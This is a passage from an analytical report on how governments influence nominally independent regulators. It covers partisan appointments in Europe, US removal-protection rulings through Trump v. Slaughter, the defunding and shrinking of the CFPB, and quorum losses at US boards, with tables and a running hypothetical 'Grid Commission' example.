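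Another doubt arises because Gilardi's index gives extra points for appointment by parliament. Where the parties in parliament divide a board's seats among themselves, the agency will have a higher score and more partisans, even though no minister is trying to make up for lost control.

The evidence that legal protection attracts allies is also weaker for agency heads alone than for whole leadership teams. In *Credibility vs. Control*, published a year earlier, Ennser-Jedenastik divided about 300 heads into three groups by their agency's legal protection. Government allies made up 20% of the heads in the least protected group, 29% in the middle group and 23% in the most protected group. He concluded that governments did not use appointments on a large scale to compensate for lost influence, which is close to the opposite of his 2016 conclusion. These are raw percentages, and with only about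 a hundred heads in each group, the true difference between the most and least protected groups could be anywhere from about −8 to +15 percentage points. But the theory predicts the strongest effect for heads, so the unclear result is a real weakness in the evidence.

### Four large countries

In *Regulation after delegation*, Thatcher (2002) found much less cause for concern. He studied the leaders of competition, utilities, finance and broadcasting regulators in Britain, France, Germany and Italy between 1990 and 2001.

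| | Britain | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held or stood for public office | 1 of 33 | 4 of 46 | 2 of 13 | 13 of 41 |
| Publicly known party ties | 0 of 33 | 21 of 46 | 5 of 13 | 30 of 41 |
| Resigned before the end of their term | 5 of 33 | 6 of 46 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 41 |

No government formally dismissed any of them, and many who resigned left for personal reasons or a better job. Ministers also rarely overruled the agencies. Germany's economics minister, for example, overturned only six of the cartel office's merger decisions between 1973 and 2000. Thatcher concluded that politicians had not packed the agencies with party politicians, except in Italy, where almost every member of the communications regulator had clear party ties.

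Thatcher's figures are closer to Ennser-Jedenastik's than his conclusion suggests. In Thatcher's data, 46% of French regulators and 38% of German ones had publicly known party ties. Ennser-Jedenastik puts the shares of government allies at 41% and 32%. The samples, periods and definitions differ, but for these two countries the disagreement is mostly about whether such shares are high. Thatcher stresses that few of the regulators with party ties had ever run for office and that most regulators had no known ties.

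The definition of a party link matters more in Britain. Sir Gordon Borrie, the long-serving head of the Office of Fair Trading, had stood unsuccessfully for Parliament in the 1950s. Thatcher did not count him as publicly linked to a party because that link had faded by the 1970s, but a past candidacy is enough under Ennser-Jedenastik's rules. Thatcher also did not compare agencies with strong and weak statutory protection, so his study doesn't test whether governments are more likely to appoint allies to protected posts.

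*The third force*, Thatcher's later article on the same four countries, offers two explanations for the restraint he found. Politicians may have had other ways to control the agencies, or they may have decided that leaving the agencies alone was worth the loss of control. The record fits both explanations, so this is another case of observational equivalence. The 1990s may also have been an unusually easy decade for regulators. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher 2022) describes how elected officials have since challenged the legitimacy of such bodies and sometimes tried to take back their powers.

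### Who gets to stay

In his earlier study, Ennser-Jedenastik mainly examined how long agency heads kept their jobs. He followed the 300 heads, who served at 100 agencies between 2000 and 2013, and estimated each one's risk of losing office over time. He did not count departures caused by death, illness, age or term limits, or promotion to a higher office.

High formal independence protected heads with ties to an opposition party from early removal. One year after appointment, a head with opposition ties at an agency with average protection was 3.8 times as likely to lose the job as a nonpartisan head. The ratio fell to 2.3 after two years and 1.7 after three. At agencies that scored above about 49 out of 100 for protection, the study detected no added risk for heads with opposition ties, even in the first year. Heads with ties to the government lasted no longer than nonpartisans, so governments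 seem to have been removing opponents rather than favoring allies.

These estimates depend on few people. The group used to estimate the penalty included only 15 heads with opposition ties three years after appointment, and only five after four years. A simpler version of the model, which assumed the same penalty at every agency, found no significant effect once it included controls. Nonpartisan heads of more independent agencies faced a higher risk of removal than nonpartisan heads of less independent ones for nearly three years, and a clearly lower risk only after six and a half. Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that more independent agencies may attract more attention from politicians and the press.

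The rule of law cannot explain why opponents kept their posts longer at the more protected agencies. For it to do so, countries with a stronger rule of law would need both stronger statutes and better-behaved governments, but in his data their statutes were weaker.

A statute can both encourage governments to appoint allies and protect opponents, because most of its provisions limit what a government can do after the appointment. Suppose a government appoints an ally to head the Grid Commission for seven years and loses an election a year later. The ally now has ties to the opposition, and the dismissal rule protects him from the new government for the remaining six years. Ennser-Jedenastik found no systematic difference in survival in office between heads who belonged to the opposition when appointed and those whose party lost power afterwards.

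Legal protection therefore keeps the first appointees in office, whether they are experts or party loyalists. It also gives a government another reason to appoint a loyalist when it expects to lose power, because the loyalist can continue its policy after it leaves office. Governments in Hungary and Poland entrenched their appointees in this way. A law that restricts dismissal but lets one minister choose the whole board may do more to protect that minister's preferences than the agency's independence.

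However, an ally with a secure term does not have to obey the minister who chose him. He may change his mind in office, and the minister can't dismiss him for it, though the prospect of reappointment may keep him loyal. An ally can also be an expert. Thatcher gives the example of Giuliano Amato, a professor and politician who headed Italy's competition authority from 1994 to 1997. Ennser-Jedenastik did not test whether allies make different decisions from other appointees. The best evidence that they do comes from central banks, where Vuletin and Zhu found that inflation rose after governments replaced governors with their allies.

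### The Portuguese energy regulator

In the fall of 2006, Portugal's energy regulator, ERSE, proposed raising electricity charges by up to 16% for 2007. Artificially low prices had left a shortfall of €399 million in 2006, and ERSE wanted to recover a third of it the following year, according to Graeme's *Energy prices set to soar in 2007*. After an uproar, the economy minister, Manuel Pinho, said the government would change the law to halve the increase for households.

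On December 15 the Socialist government approved a decree capping the rise at 6%, which many people thought broke EU law. ERSE's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest the same day. According to Ennser-Jedenastik, the government dismissed him immediately to keep him from appearing before a parliamentary committee. Two weeks later it appointed Vítor Santos, an economics professor. Santos had served in an earlier Socialist government as state secretary for industry and energy from 1999 to 2000 and then as deputy economy minister until July 2001 (Santos 2026, *Curriculum Vitae*).

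The share price of EDP, the partly state-owned power company, rose by 2.4% in response to the decree, which postponed the cost instead of canceling it. JORAM (2007), the official gazette of Madeira, shows that later tariffs included payments towards the remaining shortfall. Investors may have cared more about getting the money eventually than about whether an independent regulator set the price.

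Santos ran ERSE until 2017. A year later, he told a parliamentary inquiry that a 2004 law on payments to power producers had tied the regulator's hands and feet, and that he had pressed successive governments to amend it (*Energy regulator 'hands and feet tied' by 2004 guaranteed payments law*, The Portugal News, 2018). If his own account is accurate, he did more than carry out orders.

Vasconcelos later headed a commission on strengthening regulators' independence at a government's request, according to Lisboeta News. Alves (2026) reports in *Comissão para o reforço da independência recomenda "imunidade orçamental efetiva"* that the commission proposed ending government vetoes in the "public interest". It also recommended paying regulators on a European scale and shortening the cooling-off period. The last two changes might attract more candidates from outside politics.

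### What the departure counts record

The two standard measures of actual independence almost completely miss what happened at ERSE. Vasconcelos left 21 months after the Socialists took office in March 2005, which is outside the six-month window for political vulnerability (VUL), so VUL does not count his replacement. The turnover rate (TOR) counts one departure, but the next ten years under a former member of a Socialist government lower the rate and make ERSE look more independent.

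The same problem arises without any open conflict. Two agencies might each have had four heads in 20 years, all of whom served full five-year terms that ended well away from any change of government. One agency might always have been led by a neutral expert and the other by an ally of the government of the day. Both would have a TOR of 0.20 and a VUL of zero, and both would score 1.28 on Hanretty and Koop's scale, above the average of 1.

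If a strong statute helps heads stay in office, it raises an agency's score in Hanretty and Koop's study of 87 agencies, whether those heads are experts or allies. The link they found between law and practice is therefore evidence that legal protection helps regulators keep their jobs, but not that it gets independent people into those jobs. Ennser-Jedenastik points out that some measures of actual independence rise with legal protection while his own falls. Researchers could combine the two kinds of measure by recording each head's departure date and ties to the appointing government.

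## Removal protection in the United States, 2010 to 2026

Removal protection, which limits dismissal to stated causes such as neglect of duty, covers party loyalists as well as experts. President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1933. Humphrey was a former Republican congressman with ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had investigated. His party loyalty had helped him get the job, according to Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Court ruled for Humphrey's estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature and a court, so its members did not use the President's executive power.

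Congress later gave removal protection to the members of dozens of other agencies. Between 2010 and 2026 the Supreme Court withdrew most of this protection but left the rest of each statute in force. This makes the United States a rare case where researchers can study the effect of removal protection on its own.

### The audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created it almost unanimously in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. Its five members serve five-year terms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints them and could originally remove them only for good cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court ended that protection because the President could not freely dismiss the SEC's members, who in turn could not freely dismiss the PCAOB's.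 The Court left the board in place, but the SEC could now dismiss its members at will.

Jones, Lindley and Smith (2025), in *Testing the Independence Hypothesis*, used this ruling to test whether removal protection affects how many members leave before their terms end. They compared the change at the PCAOB after 2010 with the change over the same period at seven agencies that kept their protection, including the National Labor Relations Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. This method, called difference-in-differences, helps separate the ruling's effect from other changes in those years. Their data run from October 2002 to March 2023 and cover 25 terms at the PCAOB and 116 at the other agencies.

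| | Early departures before the ruling | Early departures after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Seven comparison agencies | 7 | 15 | 2.1 |

Early departures at the comparison agencies roughly doubled. If the PCAOB had followed the same trend, it would have had about 4.3 early departures after the ruling. It had seven, or 63% more. The 63% difference measures the ruling's effect only if the PCAOB would have followed the same trend as the other agencies without the ruling, an assumption called parallel trends.

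The full model also accounts for how long each member had already served:

risk of early departure = baseline risk × exp(a × PCAOB + b × after + c × PCAOB × after)

Here "PCAOB" is 1 for that board's members and 0 for everyone else, and "after" is 1 from the date of the ruling. The coefficient c measures the extra change at the PCAOB, so the estimated effect is exp(c) − 1. Jones and colleagues' estimates of the average effect over the whole period after 2010 range from a 35% to a 77% increase in risk, and none is statistically significant. In the simplest version, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 77% to a risk more than nine times as high.

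Dividing the data into periods of about four years showed a clearer pattern. From June 2010 to May 2018, the risk of early departure at the PCAOB was about what the other agencies' experience predicted. From June 2018 to March 2023, it was 4.73 times the predicted level (c = 1.553). June 2018 is a cutoff only because one of the periods started then. The trends visibly separated in November 2020, and from then until March 2023 the PCAOB had five early departures, enough to replace the whole board, while the seven other agencies had two in total.

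### Protection when the parties disagree

Jones and colleagues argue that removal protection is redundant while both parties want an agency left alone, and starts to matter when they do not. For years after the ruling, the SEC apparently had little wish to use its new power. But by 2021 Democrats controlled the presidency, both chambers of Congress and the SEC, and many of them thought the PCAOB was too easy on audit firms. In May of that year Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders urged the SEC to replace the board, citing a 63% fall in enforcement actions. Within days the SEC voted to remove the chairman, William Duhnke, and it later replaced the other members. The SEC's two Republicans objected to how their colleagues had handled the dismissal, but agreed that the SEC no longer needed a cause.

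This account fits Ennser-Jedenastik's finding in Western Europe that legal protection helped agency heads with ties to the opposition keep their jobs. Jones and colleagues add an argument that opponents of removal protection could use, which is that it is unnecessary when the parties agree and entrenches one party's appointees when they disagree. But according to the credible commitment argument, protection that matters only after a government has changed its mind is working as intended, even if one party benefits at the time.

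The evidence for this account is thin, because only one agency lost its protection and most of the later departures probably followed from a single SEC decision. The model treats each term as independent evidence, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. The baseline for the 373% figure is the four years before the ruling, when the PCAOB had only one early departure. A second would have cut the estimated increase to roughly 140%. The parallel-trends check is equally fragile, because it compares two periods with one early PCAOB departure each.

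The model would also count anything else that drove members out after 2018 as an effect of the ruling. The SEC might have dismissed Duhnke even under the old rule, for example by arguing that the fall in enforcement was good cause. Jones and colleagues also use the departures they want to explain as part of their evidence that the parties had stopped agreeing about the PCAOB. A separate measure of that disagreement from before anyone left would make the test fairer.

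The eight quiet years are also hard to interpret. The ruling may have made members more obedient, because they knew that the SEC could fire them, without changing how long they served. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure members' decisions. Early departure is also not a very precise sign of political pressure, since 12 of the 24 early leavers whose party the researchers could identify left under a president of their own party.

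The effect could be smaller at other agencies, because a president usually needs the Senate to confirm a replacement and may therefore hesitate to dismiss anyone, whereas the SEC can fill an empty PCAOB seat by itself. It could also be larger, because a president can remove a member alone, while the SEC needs a majority vote.

### The dismissals of 2025

The Supreme Court next ended removal protection for the single heads of two agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020 and the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2021. Presidents of both parties have used these rulings, including Joe Biden, who fired the heads of the housing agency and the Social Security Administration. But *Humphrey's Executor* still protected most boards with several members when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

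Some of the first officials Trump dismissed served at agencies whose statutes do not restrict dismissal. He demanded the resignations of three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and fired two Democrats on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Jones and colleagues note, however, that people had traditionally regarded the privacy board as independent.

Other dismissals violated the text of the law. Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside government departments, without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice and reasons. He also fired Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board. The board's statute allows removal only after notice and a hearing, "for neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, but for no other cause". Wilcox had no hearing, and a White House official attributed her dismissal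 to policy differences.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. Trump has dismissed dozens of officials who had statutory removal protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and members of at least eight agencies sued.

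The labor board adds to the evidence from the PCAOB. The parties had fought over it for decades, yet none of its members left early in Jones and colleagues' data. That suggests the statute, and perhaps custom as well, had been restraining presidents until Trump ignored both.

Removal protection failed in practice well before the Supreme Court formally ended it. Lower courts ordered the government to reinstate Wilcox and Slaughter, but the Supreme Court suspended both orders in 2025. In Wilcox's case, it reasoned that the President may generally dismiss officials who exercise executive power on his behalf, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. An official who defied the White House that year could therefore expect a long time out of office even if she eventually won her case.

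### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the FTC's removal protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot answer for officials he cannot dismiss. He relied on debates in the first Congress in 1789 and on a 1926 decision about a postmaster. The FTC now enforces about 80 statutes. It writes binding rules, judges cases in its own hearings, and sues companies in federal court. Roberts counted all of this as executive power.

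Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent, which Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. She argued that the Constitution leaves dismissal largely to Congress and the President, and that the founders had disagreed about it. For 90 years Congress had relied on the 1935 precedent when giving agencies power, and might not have given them so much without it. She also thought presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC, because they chose its chair, could use the budget process to affect its policies and could dismiss members who neglected their duties.

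The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But most regulatory commissions have similar powers, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the President can now probably remove members of dozens of them at will. The same reasoning would presumably apply to an AGI board that wrote binding rules for AI companies. Roberts left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialized bodies such as the Tax Court from removal, and he did not say what the ruling means for lower-ranking officials and civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's broad language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

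The main exception is the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms. Trump tried to remove one governor, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Court upheld the governors' protection by five votes to four on the same day as the FTC ruling (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). Cook kept her seat because Trump had not given her sufficient notice and a chance to respond, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

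The Court justified the exception on the grounds that the country's first national banks had also influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. Sotomayor accepted that history but asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. The exception may also prove narrow in practice. Semafor reports that the Court did not fully define "cause", so a president could attempt removal again after a proper hearing.

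### The agencies without protection

The FTC shows how much an agency's other safeguards depend on removal protection. Its statute still gives members seven-year terms and allows no more than three of the five to belong to one party, but it does not guarantee the other party any seats. By firing both Democrats, Trump left the commission with only Republicans, and it still had just two members when the Court ruled. At some agencies, empty seats can also prevent any decision.

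The White House has gained control in other ways too. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the Supreme Court majority, points out that a 2025 executive order extended White House review of draft rules to many independent agencies. In 2026 the government moved tens of thousands of jobs into a category with less protection from dismissal. A president can now influence an agency's leaders, staff and rules.

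Congress could respond by taking back some of the agencies' powers. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring more than a simple majority for an agency's decisions, so that at least one member from the minority party would have to agree. That would slow the agency down, and it would work only if the minority party still had members on the board. A president could veto either change. Congress gave these powers away by simple majority, as Gorsuch notes, but may need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto and recover them.

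### Democratic control and a lost check

Supporters of the ruling argue that it makes government answer to voters again. If the President controls the FTC, Roberts wrote, people know whom to blame for its mistakes and can vote him out. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, complains that protected officials could make policy, bring cases and judge disputes with "no meaningful check on their power". This is exaggerated, because courts could overturn their decisions, Congress could cut their budgets and a president could dismiss them for misconduct. Roberts makes a better argument, supported by a 2001 article by Kagan, that agencies protected from the President are not free of politics, because Congress tends to gain the influence that he loses.

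The case for democratic control is strongest when a president dismisses a regulator to carry out a policy he campaigned on, and much weaker when he does it to reward friends or punish a company that has annoyed him. Jones and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Removal protection blocks dismissals of both kinds, and the ruling permits them. Elections are a poor defense for a single company or agency, because voters judge a president on many issues at once and cannot vote out one who is in his last term.

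Gorsuch shares part of this worry, even though he thinks the ruling was right. He describes a business out of favor with the White House that might survive an FCC investigation, only for the FTC to ban one of its trade practices and the SEC to announce a new crime. Agencies could do such things before, but no single person could direct all of them. Gorsuch wants the courts to return the agencies' lawmaking and judicial powers to Congress and the judiciary. Until that happens, the President holds those powers as well as the executive power that the majority says was always his.

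### The same statute with a lower score

The FTC's removal clause is still in the statute, but the President no longer has to obey it. Anyone scoring the agency's legal independence must therefore choose between the text and the law as courts apply it. Suppose the Grid Commission, which scored 0.71 on Gilardi's index, were an American agency with powers like the FTC's. The table shows its score under three readings, with the same rules for its head and its board.

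| What the coder scores | Dismissal | Length of term | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| The text and the ruling | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| The same, treating the term as no longer fixed | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

The third reading is defensible, since a five-year term guarantees little if the President can end it at any time. Even on that reading, the score falls by less than 0.09, and the Commission would still look well protected by Western European standards. Using Hanretty and Koop's model would not help much, because the dismissal rule has only about half the weight of having a fixed term.

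The SEC's statute has never restricted the dismissal of commissioners, so a coder who reads only the text would find no change. But presidents had generally treated commissioners as protected, and in 2010 the Supreme Court assumed that they were. After *Slaughter*, the lack of a restriction almost certainly means that the President may dismiss them at will, as Datla and Revesz had argued it should.

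Measures of actual independence could miss the change too. Political vulnerability (VUL) and the turnover rate (TOR) cover only chief executives. The FTC already got a new chair whenever the presidency changed parties, because the President picks the chair from among the members. The dismissals of Slaughter and Bedoya, who were ordinary members, would not affect either measure. To record what happened, researchers would need to track every board member and check the statute against the latest court rulings.

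## Pressure through budgets, staffing and empty seats

A government can weaken a regulator without dismissing anyone, by leaving it short of money, staff or board members. A board needs a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to count.

| Method | Who usually decides | What the agency can no longer do | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower budget | Parliament, often on the finance ministry's proposal | Pay for as many inspections, experts and court cases | A cut appears in public accounts, but people may not notice inflation eroding a frozen budget |
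| Hiring freeze | President, cabinet or finance ministry | Replace people who leave | Low, because nobody loses a job |
| Mass layoffs | The agency's head, often at the government's request | Run whole programs | High, and employees can sue |
| Control of pay | Parliament or finance ministry | Compete with regulated firms for lawyers and engineers | Low |
| Empty seats | Whoever nominates and confirms members | Vote, once it has no quorum | The vacancy is public, but the reason for it may not be |
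| Threat of any of these | Any politician with influence over them | Nothing formally, but staff may avoid cases that would anger ministers | Often none |

A modest cut can do a lot of damage, because the law requires an agency to perform some duties and it can save only on the rest. Suppose the Grid Commission has 100 staff. Sixty do work that the law requires, such as issuing licences and publishing reports, and the other 40 investigate power companies. If 8% of the staff leave each year and a hiring freeze stops the Commission from replacing them, it will have about 72 people after four years. The required work still takes 60, so only 12 can investigate. The Commission has then lost 28% of its staff but 70% of its investigators, without any minister having mentioned investigations.

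### The CFPB's protected funding

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees mortgages, student loans and other financial products, had unusually strong protection for its budget. Congress created it in 2010 and funded it outside the yearly budget process. Each quarter the director decides how much money the agency reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to an annual cap. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025) explains that the cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising labor costs. The statute bars the congressional committees that control spending from reviewing the transfers. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024.

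In early 2025 President Trump fired the CFPB's director, Rohit Chopra, and made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, its acting head. Vought requested no money from the Federal Reserve, saying the CFPB's reserves were already excessive. Mick Mulvaney, an acting director in Trump's first term, had done the same, but for only one quarter of fiscal 2018. The CFPB's *Funds transfer requests*, a public list of its letters to the Federal Reserve, shows none between February 8, 2025 and January 9, 2026.

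In July 2025, Congress lowered the CFPB's funding cap from 12% to 6.5%. The Justice Department also advised that the CFPB could not lawfully request any money. The statute allows transfers only from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the Federal Reserve had been losing money since September 2022, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB does an about face on its funding from Fed* (2026).

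The agency was operating on reserves that it expected to run out in early 2026. In December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson found that new money was necessary to stop the administration from shutting the agency down. Vought then requested $145 million, while disagreeing with her order (Bloomberg Law's *Trump's CFPB Seeks $145 Million From Fed Following Court Order* (2026)). He requested $75.8 million for the next quarter, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Vought requests $75.8 million for CFPB for 3rd quarter of fiscal year* (2026). Vought's *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (2026) requested $51.7 million for the last quarter of the fiscal year. He wrote in it that he was complying with the court and that the agency could perform its duties with much less.

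| Fiscal year (starting the previous October) | Cap | Requested | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $785 million | $729 million | 93% |
| 2025 | $823 million, cut to $446 million in July | $494 million, all under Chopra | 60% of the original cap |
| 2026 | $467 million | $273 million | 58% |

The lower cap explains only part of the fall, because Vought requested $194 million less in 2026 than the new cap allowed. In September 2026 another federal judge ruled that the attempt to halt the CFPB's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, after two others had ruled similarly (Berry 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

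Congress designed the CFPB's funding to bypass its own spending committees, and the 12% formula survived many hostile bills over 14 years. But the design depended on a director who wanted the money. After the Supreme Court ended the director's removal protection in 2020, a president could install a director who didn't want it.

### Staff losses without layoffs

The administration first tried to lay off up to 90% of the CFPB's employees, but Judge Jackson blocked mass layoffs in March 2025. An appeals panel sided with the administration that August, but the full court set that decision aside in December. In June 2026 the court refused to let the agency immediately carry out a new plan to cut about two-thirds of the workforce, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026).

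The following month a judge approved an agreement between the CFPB and its union to pause layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). In September a Senate committee advanced the president's nominee, Brian Johnson, on a party-line vote (Williams 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

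The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 2026) that the bureau's workforce still fell by 679 people, or almost 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirements and voluntary departures. During that time the bureau reduced benefits, closed its regional offices and announced that everyone would have to work in Washington. The move is also on hold until a new director arrives, but employees who expect a layoff or a forced move have good reason to look for another job. Courts can block dismissals much more easily than they can prevent these departures.

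The plan for further cuts comes from the agency's deputy director, Gradler (2026), in *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*.

| Division | Authorized posts, fiscal 2025 | Staff in March 2026 | Posts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 523 | 350 | 77 |
| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 |
| Research, monitoring and regulations | 228 | 142 | 125 |
| Consumer complaints and education | 152 | 127 | 90 |
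| Whole agency | 1,723 | 1,174 | 556 |

Gradler argued that the new cap made cuts mathematically unavoidable, because pay alone accounted for $526 million of the $806 million budget for fiscal 2025. He was right that the agency could not afford all its old posts. But at that budget's average of about $468,000 per post, including offices, contracts and all other costs, the new cap would pay for about 1,000 people, far more than the 556 he wanted to keep. He also wrote that the plan reflected the leadership's own priorities.

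The CFPB division that examines financial firms would keep 15% of its authorized posts, enforcement would keep 20%, and complaints and education would keep 59%. This resembles the Grid Commission example. The statute requires the CFPB to run a complaints service and a financial education office, but it leaves the director more choice about how many firms to examine or sue.

The agency has already cut back sharply on this work. GAO found that it closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Under the new priorities, it has opened one enforcement case, whereas it used to open between 8 and 56 a year. A staff shortage can't explain this, because the enforcement division still had 137 people in March 2026. The leaders chose to do less, saying they wanted to reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of their authority. Supporters of presidential control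 would see nothing wrong with that choice.

The loss of staff matters more than the priorities for the next director who disagrees with them. She could change the priorities in a week, but she would probably need years to hire and train hundreds of examiners.

Congress also had trouble finding out what was happening at the CFPB. According to GAO's January report, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the bureau declined in 2025 to meet GAO's auditors or give them the information they requested, citing the lawsuits. The bureau later answered many questions, but not those about trends in supervision.

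### Boards that cannot vote

The best-documented American case of a missing quorum involves the Merit Systems Protection Board, which has three seats. The board hears appeals from federal employees against dismissal and other discipline, so the government is a party to its cases. It does not regulate private firms.

The Merit Systems Protection Board had one member or none, and so no quorum, from January 7, 2017 to March 3, 2022. Its administrative judges could still make initial decisions, but nobody could vote on petitions to review them, so an employee who petitioned in early 2017 had to wait more than five years for a board that could rule. According to the board's *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory*, 3,793 cases were waiting when the quorum returned. The new members needed two and a half years to clear most of them, and 226 remained at the start of October 2024 (Government Executive's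 *Federal employee appeals board has nearly eliminated the backlog* (2024)).

Government Executive attributes the shutdown to inaction by Congress. Leaving a seat empty requires no decision, so there is no order to challenge in court. When a president nominates members and the Senate confirms them, each can also blame the other for the delay, so it is very hard to tell from a vacancy alone whether anyone wanted to weaken the board.

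The board lost its quorum again for most of 2025, after Trump fired Cathy Harris and another member retired. Government Executive's *High case numbers could snarl federal employees who appeal their removals* (2025) reports that by July the board had received 11,166 appeals in the fiscal year, twice its usual workload. About 1,300 petitions were pending in September, according to Mondaq. The Senate restored the quorum in October by confirming James Woodruff. A government that is dismissing its employees benefits when the body that could reinstate them cannot rule, whether or not the government planned this.

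With only two members, the board has a quorum but can't decide a case if either has to withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* reports that such withdrawals often leave the board unable to act.

European boards can have the same problem, as when two resignations left Slovenia's energy regulator without a quorum.

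### The Danish resignation

The prospect of budget cuts can be enough to make an agency's head leave. Steen Gade left Denmark's environment agency when he expected the government to severely cut its funding. Hanretty and Koop classify his departure as a political resignation, based on a 2003 Danish newspaper report.

They report what Gade believed, not what happened to the agency's budget. A government that campaigned on spending less on the environment may cut an agency's budget without meaning to punish it, though the effect on inspections would be the same.

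If Gade had stayed and quietly dropped some expensive cases to protect the rest of the budget, the agency would have had a lower turnover rate (TOR) and looked more independent. Turnover therefore reflects budget pressure only when an agency's head objects strongly enough to leave.

### Whether fees protect a regulator

Many regulators fund themselves with fees from the firms they oversee. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments design agencies, reports that many people consider self-funding the most important protection, ahead of removal protection. An agency that needs politicians to approve its budget each year remains effectively under their control, however secure its head's job is.

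The annual budget also gives politicians more precise tools than an overall cut. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can fund some of an agency's activities and forbid spending on others, including writing particular rules. An agency may then keep its whole budget but be unable to take an action that a powerful industry opposes.

The low weight of funding in the latent trait model is weak evidence about whether fees protect a regulator. The CFPB is a better test. Fees would have avoided the dispute over "combined earnings", since they do not depend on whether the Federal Reserve makes a profit. But a director could still have charged firms less than the agency needed, and Congress could still have capped the total. Self-funding mainly prevents routine interference by legislators and offers much less protection against a hostile director or a majority willing to change the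 law.

Bills in Congress still threaten the CFPB. Some would set its funding cap at zero, and another would move its employees to the government's general pay scale, which the Congressional Research Service says would probably reduce their pay. Even if every bill fails, examiners have to consider them when deciding whether to stay.

Carrigan and Poole found relatively little empirical evidence for the usual objection to fees, which is that they make a regulator dependent on its industry. This is only mildly reassuring, because a regulator who quietly favors firms is about as hard to detect as one who quietly obeys a minister. Carrigan and Poole also conclude that factors such as the number of veto players and how often staff move between agencies can matter as much as, or more than, formal protections like self-funding.

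The CFPB's history is good evidence that budgets can change with politics even when legislators do not set them. The gap between the funding cap and the director's requests was widest in fiscal 2018, at $282 million, when Mulvaney requested no money for one quarter. It shrank to $30 million in 2023 under Chopra and grew to $194 million in 2026 under Vought. This is evidence of steering more than of punishment, since a director who wants less enforcement would ask for less money.

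### Measures that outsiders can calculate

Budgets, vacancies and staff numbers are often public, so a reader can look for pressure that TOR and political vulnerability (VUL) miss.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What else could explain a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Real budget per case | Budget after inflation, divided by the number of incoming cases | General austerity, a rising workload, a shift to more complicated cases |
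| Share of seat-months vacant | Months that seats stood empty, divided by seats × months in the period | A slow legislature, a shortage of qualified candidates |
| Days without a quorum | Days when too few members were in office to vote | Illness, or several terms that happened to end together |
| Staff departures after a change of government | Share of staff who left in the following year, minus the share who left in the year before | Retirements, better pay elsewhere, cuts across the whole government |

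Suppose that over two years, one of the Grid Commission's five seats is empty for all 24 months and another for six. Seats are then vacant for 30 of 120 seat-months, or 25%. If the quorum is three, the Commission can vote throughout. If it is four, the Commission cannot vote for six months. The share of vacant seats therefore needs to be read together with the quorum rule.

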